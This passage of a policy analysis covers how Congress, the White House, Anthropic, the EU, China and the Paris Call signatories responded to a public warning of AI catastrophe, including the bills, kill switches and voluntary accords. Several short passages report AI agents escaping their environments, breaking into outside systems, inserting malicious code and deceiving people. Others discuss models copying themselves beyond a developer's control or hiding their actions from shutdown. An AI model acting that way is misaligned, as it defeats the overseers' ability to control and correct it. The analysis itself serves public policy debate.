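Coxon told Fox that he hadn't coordinated his resignation with a third party. He had obviously arranged the story with the Journal, so he presumably took the question to be about advocacy groups. He told CNN that he had at first planned only to quit, then decided he wanted the resignation to be of some use, but hadn't meant it to go viral. Lambert suspects that he told advocates in advance and asked them to share the thread, which Lambert regards as normal practice. But the three officers follow AI news for a living and could have seen the Journal's story, which was already online.

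Some planning is therefore certain, and more is plausible, but none of it shows that Anthropic was behind the thread. Tallinn funds a lot of AI safety advocacy, including ControlAI's, so it is unsurprising that these groups share a donor. Planning also can't explain why the thread spread so widely, because campaigners arrange exclusives and ask friends for reposts all the time, and hardly any of them get a hundredth of this attention.

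#### Fear as marketing

The post's timing looked convenient for Anthropic. Axios reported that the company expected to begin marketing its shares in mid-October at the earliest, in a sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Critics again argued that warnings of extinction advertise AI products and encourage rules that favour the largest companies.

Coxon replied that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. That is a good answer about Anthropic, but it is incomplete because he still held shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own public offering. It also doesn't apply to Hubinger or Marks, who still worked at Anthropic, which was about to sell shares.

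The companies' behaviour is better evidence of whether the thread was marketing. Axios reported that the labs were "in full panic" that week about the public's dislike of AI, and feared that both parties would rush to slow it down before the elections. When reporters asked Anthropic about the thread, it talked about its strong safeguards and the benefits of AI. David Sacks, who had long accused the company of fearmongering, demanded that it postpone the share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. Planning all this as marketing would have been a strange risk to take with a $2 trillion sale. A warning can still be both sincere and good for sales, and Amodei's agreement a few days later let Anthropic present itself as the company that understood the danger.

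### Lambert's doubts about runaway self-improvement

Lambert defends Coxon's good faith but thinks he is wrong about the technology. AI tools already do much of the work of AI research and are superhuman in some fields, such as mathematics, so many researchers conclude that AI will take over more and more of its own development until it surpasses people at everything relevant. Lambert thinks they underrate how much depends on people, who still have to build the models and decide how an organisation spends its resources. He also expects AI to remain brilliant at tasks with a clear goal and much weaker in intuition and creativity. He had argued earlier, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a sudden takeoff.

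Lambert also has a theory about why insiders disagree with him. Many of them bet on AI long before it was fashionable and have repeatedly been right, and he admits that they forecast its progress better than he could have. But he thinks working among people with what he calls a "religious energy" distorts their judgement, and that their past success doesn't guarantee they are right about what comes next. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological threats seriously.

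Lambert's point about creativity is his weakest. He cites OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, as one of the year's breakthroughs. It is hard to see how a system could do original mathematics at that level without something that deserves to be called creativity. He can answer that mathematics is easier to train for because it is unusually easy to check. Insiders also have evidence he lacks, because they work with models weeks before anyone outside sees them.

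If Lambert is right about the pace of self-improvement, that weakens Coxon's date more than his general claim. Slower self-improvement would make a catastrophe by 2030 less likely and give people more time to notice trouble and respond. But it would not show that they could control a superintelligence that arrived in 2040, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling one applies however soon it arrives.

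## What Congress and the White House did after the September 2026 warnings

Jacob Coxon posted his warning on a Tuesday evening, eight weeks before the midterm elections and while the House was in recess. Dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action by that Friday, but by early December Congress had passed no law on the danger he described. By then the House had passed a bill about the electricity costs of data centres, Donald Trump had told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and six AI companies had promised him that they would regulate themselves.

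### The first calls for action

The first responses came on X and television. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to convene a special session on AI. Ted Cruz, who had led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI, went on The View and pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026).

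Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that most of the lawmakers who spoke up were Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. They wanted very different things. Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland demanded that OpenAI open its models to federal safety reviews. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had already co-sponsored a bill on shutting AI systems down, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking.

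Democrats said the most but had little power to act because Republicans controlled both chambers. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). Others were already talking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York wanted AI to be a top priority for the next Congress. Greg Landsman of Ohio told Solender the issue was "so straightforward", and thought AI would be much easier to deal with than the national debt.

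Even Democrats did not agree on how to respond. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, called a meeting to debate what the party should do, while Barack Obama was privately urging it to make AI a top priority. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

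### Trump's three replies

Trump first replied on Thursday 10 September, saying he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction. On Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, he blamed the warnings on "very negative forces" (CNA (2026), in *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*). He said they were bringing up things that wouldn't happen, and that "whoever wins AI wins". He also insisted that the technology would do "more good than bad" (Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*).

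It was hard to tell who the negative forces were. Basu (2026) pointed out in *Washington's AI paralysis* that the calls to slow down were by then coming from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Trump had spent twenty months promoting these firms as the country's champions against China.

On Monday Trump called the warnings a hoax in a post linked in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. He asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, and he compared the fear of AI "destroying Humanity" to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He wrote that China's president had just promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way, complained that Google wanted to build a plant in Finland because American permits were too hard to get, and predicted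 that AI and data centres would be a bigger economic engine than oil or the internet.

His opening question is a good one, but it supports the opposite conclusion. If rules really would ruin the companies, their leaders are unlikely to be asking for them as a trick. Many of Trump's own allies, including venture capitalists in Silicon Valley, believed instead that the biggest developers were spreading alarm to lock in rules that favoured them. The same rule can't both ruin the companies and favour them. A licence that only large firms can afford might well protect Anthropic and OpenAI, but a ban on their main product would be a disaster for them. Anyone who calls the warnings a money grab therefore has to say which rule would benefit the companies.

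The hoax post did not address whether people could control a system much more capable than they are. A second post that day came slightly closer. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He had some grounds for claiming that power, because in June his administration had used export controls to take Anthropic's best models offline at short notice. But those models were already in use, and a president who relies on improvised powers has to notice the danger before using them.

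### Johnson and the Republicans who disagreed with Trump

Johnson was more measured but agreed that the fears of extinction were overstated. He argued that companies didn't need the government to slow them down, telling reporters on 15 September, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He ruled out a moratorium because the United States would "lose our edge to China". This is the usual race framing, which is a better argument against a moratorium than against testing, and most of the bills in Congress called for testing.

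The Speaker said on NBC that he would recall the House to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", but he warned Congress against rushing into rules it didn't yet understand. Two bipartisan bills were already before the House, and he had more influence than anyone over whether they got a vote. He preferred to start with a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI labs.

Johnson also suggested that the panic was political. "We're 49 days out from an election," he said. "A catastrophe is created, the media gets spun up." He offered no evidence that anyone had timed the warnings for the election, and if Democrats had planned it, they would presumably have had a policy ready. He said that by "hoax" Trump meant only the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years, but Trump's post applied the word more broadly, to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all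 other things bad".

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) summarised their answers. Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring, said, "It's not a hoax," and told anyone advising the president otherwise to look at what Anthropic had seen. Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually stay close to Trump, disagreed with him on the record. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", in which AI becomes something like an independent species that doesn't share human values and no longer works for us. His concern was closer to what Eliezer Yudkowsky has been saying for two decades than to what most senators had said about AI.

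A dozen is a small fraction of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and they risked little by disagreeing with Trump about a word while no vote was due. Tillis rejected "hoax" but still wanted the industry to begin by regulating itself, with Congress perhaps making some of its rules law later. Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, went further, saying that a new essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. His statement is unusually direct evidence of influence, because few politicians that month named the warning that had changed their mind. However, he was also running in a swing state where AI was unpopular.

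John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was the most important Republican to disagree. On 14 September, the day of the hoax post, he said of the most advanced models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he called the threats real and said that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune helps decide what the Senate votes on, and he was writing his own bill.

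### What the proposals would do

Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September. Only a few dealt with catastrophic risk, and those took quite different approaches.

On 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Violators could get up to 20 years in prison. Like Alex Sobel's British bill, it also covers precursors to superintelligence, by outlawing systems with certain listed traits. The libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's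 AI* (2026), that the bill would cover models already in use. Any ban that takes effect early enough to be useful will be open to some version of this objection, so it matters a great deal how carefully the drafters choose the traits.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, to set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". After the warnings, they wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote. They argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", mainly citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

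Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" that a person can activate, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Kennedy's kill-switch bill would instead leave the switch under the companies' control. That matters in a race, because a company that fears losing its lead may be slow to turn off its best model. Neither switch would help much if a model had already copied itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, or if it could hide what it was doing until too late. A shutdown rule is still useful against the less capable systems that escaped in July.

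The broadest of the bipartisan bills is the Frontier Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to submit to independent evaluation, report serious safety incidents and publish safety frameworks that cover whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The Commerce Department would be in charge, which Trahan said would keep the work in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus". Much of the bill resembles the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

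The Frontier Act would also preempt state laws on AI development for three years. When the sponsors released a first draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Within weeks, the sponsors narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing, which won over some of the critics. The previous autumn, Trahan had attacked the proposed ban on state AI laws, so her support for a limited version is a concession. In return she would get a national standard, which the 2025 moratorium did not offer. States would lose the power to pass stricter laws on AI development for three years, which is a long time given how fast the technology is changing.

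Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI with subpoena power. A select committee is a temporary panel on one subject that usually can't send bills to the floor, but it could make company leaders testify under oath about the private fears Coxon described. Lieu privately pitched the same idea to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked it because it might take work from the committees they already sat on, though most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also favoured a select committee, because it could learn about AI and "do that work for me".

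| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (D) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and listed precursors; pause on advanced AI; new federal department; prison terms | Unveiled 23 September; not law |
| AI evaluation programme | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Energy Department tests advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced before the warnings; sponsors demanded a vote in September; not law |
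| Kill-switch bill (House) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Developers build in a shutdown switch; Homeland Security can order its use | Introduced before the warnings; not law |
| Kill-switch bill (Senate) | Kennedy (R) | Companies build and control a shutdown switch | Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September; not law |
| Frontier Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Published frameworks, independent evaluation, incident reports; preempts state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced before the warnings; not law |
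| Testing and reporting bill | Thune (R), Klobuchar (D), with Cruz (R) | Companies test for and report catastrophic risks; possible duty of care | Talks stalled by 29 September |
| Select committee | Gallego (D) in the Senate; Lieu (D) in the House | Investigation, with subpoena power in Gallego's version | Proposed; House Democratic leaders undecided in September |

The bills all count as formal proposals, the third level of response, which the Thune–Klobuchar talks had not quite reached. Very little of this was new. Hawley was promoting his bill in April, the Frontier Act began as a draft in June, and Axios reported on Sanders's planned ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post, so the warnings can't have produced any of these. They gave the sponsors an audience and a reason to ask for a vote, which is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts when a frightening event happens after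 policies have already been written.

### How the Thune–Klobuchar talks stalled

The best chance of a law in 2026 was a bill that Thune was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had gotten a similar bill through committee in the previous Congress. Few AI proposals have had such powerful sponsors. Thune ran the Senate's agenda, and Cruz, who was working with them, chaired the Commerce Committee, which would have to approve the bill.

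On 10 September, two days after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had posted her concerns on X. Cantwell, who wasn't one of the negotiators, opposed a light-touch approach and didn't want a weak federal standard to override state laws.

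Senate negotiators hadn't settled how strict the bill should be. The mildest version would make companies test their models for catastrophic risks and report the results. A stronger version would make them responsible for designing safe products and reducing major known risks, with a role for the federal courts (Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). By 15 September the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

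Lawyers call an obligation like this a duty of care. It goes well beyond disclosure, because a company that honestly published a reckless plan would satisfy a disclosure rule but still breach the duty. California's SB 1047 included such a duty, but the three state laws that followed did not. The bill's effect on extinction risk could also depend on the word "known". A company knows that its model can find software flaws because it has watched the model do so. Whether a future system might escape human control is disputed, and a company's lawyers could argue that this risk is not yet known.

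That same Tuesday, Thune still called the bill the "right approach" but wondered whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, couldn't see a solution that would get a vote in the time left. Cruz said his committee was working hard and asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Republican senators also had their weekly policy lunch that Tuesday, a day after Trump's hoax post, and several said they hadn't discussed AI regulation in any depth.

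On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) described the window for action before the election as "essentially shut" in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*. Kennedy was about to ask the Senate to pass his kill-switch bill by unanimous consent, which skips committee and debate but fails if a single senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that passing any broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably also in the weeks after it.

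By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar both said there would be no committee action before the election. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz as saying, "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." A committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

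Senators usually blamed a lack of time, and time was short. But the disagreements resurfaced on 11 September, when the Senate still had about three weeks of work ahead of it. The bill's problem was less a need for drafting or a place on the schedule than a dispute over how much Congress should demand of the companies and whether states could demand more. The same dispute was part of the 2025 fight over the moratorium, when Cruz and Cantwell were also on opposite sides. Cantwell couldn't block the bill alone, but it needed 60 votes in the full Senate, and her objections could turn Democrats against it.

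Trump's opposition made compromise less attractive. Republicans would have had to take a vote that divided their party shortly before an election, on a bill the president might veto. Democrats had reason to hold out for a stricter bill if they expected to win seats. A senator of either party who sincerely feared loss of control might still have preferred to wait, judging a weak law with preemption to be worse than no law until January.

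The House passed one AI bill before leaving for its six-week recess, on the electricity costs of data centres. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless" and the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election. Johnson had lined up the bill within days of Coxon's post. Electricity costs were an issue voters could already feel, and legislating on them let members show concern about AI without deciding anything about its risks.

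### The White House accord

The summit Johnson wanted took place at the White House on the day that news of the stalled talks came out. Trump met the heads of the leading technology companies, and six AI firms signed an agreement with him (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The firms promised four layers of controls and audits for their most advanced models, including internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord left open the possibility of turning these promises into law, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

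The accord is an official statement, the second level of response. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules. It is "morally binding", which means that a company that breaks its word will face embarrassment.

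The accord is still a considerable shift for a president who had called the danger a hoax two weeks earlier, since it includes independent audits. Thune may have been right that Trump's mind was less made up than his posts suggested. But Trump gave up nothing by agreeing to the accord, and it was exactly what Johnson had asked for, so it may only show that he was willing to be seen doing something. Joe Biden began in a similar way in July 2023, with voluntary commitments from seven companies, and added a binding order three months later.

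Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order counts as binding action, the fourth level, because agencies have to obey it, but that level measures only legal force. The order could even hurt the proposal by Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence, which will sound absurd to many potential supporters if the government uses "Super Intelligence" for a chatbot that answers questions about taxes.

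### Pacing the frontier

Amodei had published his own three-step proposal on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of AI together. The United States would also seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

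David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic really thought frontier AI was advancing too fast, they should slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do so too. Johnson made the same argument.

It is a fair challenge to a company's sincerity, and an executive who says the pace is dangerous should have to explain why he is keeping it up. As a policy, though, it doesn't address Coxon's explanation that Anthropic races because it believes nobody else would act responsibly. If that belief is right, a company that slows down alone gives up its lead, and somebody else builds the most dangerous system about as soon as it would have been built anyway. Sacks can reply that this is a convenient excuse, and that no company has been able to prove it by slowing down alone.

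Two months later Anthropic tried it on a small scale. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to allow time to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, and had begun working with outside evaluators.

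Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic trained such a model every three months, the delay would take up only about 15% of the time before the next one arrived. But it applies to a company's internal use of its models before release, which hardly any existing rule covers.

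Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The pause is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, but its effect on the world may be tiny. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the group already favoured a much longer pause, but even a delay ten times as long would be less than a month. Anthropic has now done what Sacks suggested, and the result supports the view that one company can't slow the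 field much by itself.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei's plan could fit within the existing lead if alignment takes about a year, but no purely domestic slowdown is enough if it takes a decade. Nobody knows how long it will take, and Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about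 this more than he argues for it.

Anthropic's measures don't belong to any of the four levels, because no government took them and the company can drop them whenever it likes. Amodei seems to accept this, since most of his essay outlines federal legislation. The law would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and give the government a way to pace frontier AI development. He wants the law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. That puts him closer to Cantwell than to the sponsors of the Frontier Act.

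### The bills and the committee after the election

Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, and they think the change could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Basu had predicted in September that consensus on federal rules was unlikely before early 2029, whoever won Congress. The obstacle he had in mind remains, since Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes.

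Supporters of a ban have since added a more limited aim. Reason reported in November that Casar had called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Sanders kept pressing for the full ban and called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). Casar's new proposal is close to Amodei's speed limit and addresses a danger similar to the one Evan Hubinger had in mind when he gave his 10% figure. Casar, a left-wing Democrat, and Amodei, whose company he wants to restrain, now agree on which step is the most dangerous, though Casar would forbid it and Amodei's outline still has to define when self-improvement becomes "full".

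A select committee would be easier to create than any of the bills would be to enact, because it needs only a simple majority vote in the House and not the president's approval. As of September, Jeffries hadn't decided whether to create one if his party won, and the chairs of existing committees still have reason to protect their jurisdiction. If created with subpoena power, the committee could demand internal risk assessments from companies that until now have chosen what to disclose.

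## Responses from Europe, China and the United Nations in autumn 2026

While Congress argued over its bills, governments elsewhere agreed more easily on what they wanted. Two weeks after Jacob Coxon's post, the leaders of 21 countries called for mandatory testing of the most capable models. By late November the head of the United Nations was asking for a global framework within a year. Most of these governments have little direct power over the companies Coxon warned about. China's response matters most to the American debate, because opponents of a slowdown argue that China would keep developing AI even if the United States slowed down.

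### Europe's call for global rules

Three days after Coxon's post, Sabah's *AB'den yapay zeka için küresel kurallar çağrısı* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said in Dublin that the risks of AI called for global rules. On 16 September Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the European Parliament that she would invite the main labs to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier" (The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026)).

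She almost certainly took the phrase from Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published four days earlier. She had quoted the extinction statement just as directly in 2023. But supporting what companies already do voluntarily is a modest aim for the president of a body that enforces a law.

The Commission was firmer about that law, the AI Act. It insisted that AI companies must prove they are safe to be allowed to operate in Europe, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. In October it maintained that the Act was strong enough because companies have to assess and reduce risks or face huge fines and even bans (Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026)). A ban can keep a model off the European market, but it can't stop an American or Chinese company from building one, and it wouldn't keep out a system that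 had escaped human control. The Commission therefore has good reason to want global rules even if its own law is as strong as it claims.

Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported complaints from within the EU that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, campaigns for strict rules and has an interest in publicising such complaints. However, the threat of a ban means little if the Commission lacks the staff to investigate.

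On 22 September the Dutch government published the call from the 21 leaders. Finland and Norway led the initiative, and the Commission joined it. Besides mandatory testing, the leaders raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Uuk notes that Virkkunen later promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance, and pointed to AI agents that had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people over the summer. Because these incidents had already happened, they are harder to call a hoax than a prediction about 2030.

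In Britain, Alex Sobel introduced his bill to ban superintelligence a few hours before Coxon posted, so the post can't have prompted it. The publicity may have helped his supporters gather signatures for their letter to the prime minister, though. Ministers turned to diplomacy instead of a ban. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. With common standards, Britain wouldn't have to restrict AI alone, but waiting for them postpones a difficult decision.

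### China's position and Trump's account of it

In his 14 September post calling the warnings a hoax, Donald Trump wrote that Xi Jinping had just promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. A few days earlier, Trump had said that the United States led China by about a year and that his real concern was failing to "win AI" (Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). If he reported Xi's promise correctly, it supports the premise that China will not slow down.

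Xi's public remarks had a different emphasis. When he visited Washington later that month, he said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). He and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's state news agency, Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control (Xiong, 2026).

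The two versions don't strictly conflict, since a leader can promise not to hold AI back and still want people to control it. Both come from interested parties. Trump was arguing against regulation when he described Xi's view, and Xinhua tends to present China as the responsible power. But Xi's own government published the remarks about human control, while the promise not to hold AI back comes from Trump.

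There is a small reason to treat the White House's accounts of such agreements with caution. In September it announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of AI. In Xinhua's November account, Trump talks about cooperation on "super intelligence", but Xi still talks about artificial intelligence.

At the September summit, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). Both countries confirmed the dialogue, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help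 keep disputes from escalating. The channel could be valuable if a model escapes in one country and attacks computers in the other, but only if the government responsible is willing to admit it.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua's account doesn't mention a military agreement. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the agreement Bessent described would go considerably further. It would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war, but it wouldn't affect whether a company can control a superintelligence it has built.

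On the day he met Xi, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Three days earlier, his Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent argued that American labs had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

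People who argue that a rival won't slow down can no longer easily claim that China refuses even to discuss AI safety, but they can still argue that it would keep building if the United States stopped, because Xi never offered to stop or slow anything. He also risks little by appealing for coordination while Trump rejects global rules, since nobody is asking China to accept a limit. American negotiators could test him by proposing a specific limit that both sides can verify, but neither government has announced such a proposal.

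### The Paris Call

Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Sam Altman, Amodei and Bessent took part. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries as signatories (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

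The signatories name loss of control as a risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They don't mention extinction or superintelligence. Their main promises come with qualifications:

| Subject | Promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers support evaluation by qualified independent experts | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistent with existing practices |
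| Incident alerts | Signatories commit to sharing information on serious incidents, including failures of control | They "recognize the value" of better reporting and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help |
| Shutdown | Developers build ways to shut down models, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within the developer's control |
| Publication | Signatories publish test findings in a standard format | Only findings that are not sensitive |
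| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Only for concerns on reasonable grounds |
| Open-weight models | Developers acknowledge the danger of people stripping out safeguards | No specific action |

The promise on outside testing is weak because companies that already admit testers need do nothing new, and others can argue that outside testing isn't appropriate or isn't their existing practice. The shutdown promise is better because the laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such requirement, but it does not cover a copy that has escaped.

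Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, pointed out that the signatories set no common level of risk at which they would all have to stop. Each company will still decide that for itself. There are no deadlines either, so it will be hard to show that a signatory has broken its word. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks enforcement power.

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration, but the US government didn't, even though Bessent took part. China, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI didn't sign either. The leaders of Google and SpaceXAI had been among those calling for a slower pace in September.

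The Paris declaration has the support of fewer countries than the September call by the 21 leaders. It also asks for less, supporting testing where appropriate instead of making it mandatory. The wording is probably weaker because companies signed the declaration too, and governments can't expect companies to sign a rule they dislike. More countries may still join, because the declaration remains open to new endorsements.

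Some governments seem to have wanted more than others. In the Canadian version, the participants want immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The host's version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch version add "verification", which rivals who don't trust each other would need more than the other three.

### The United Nations

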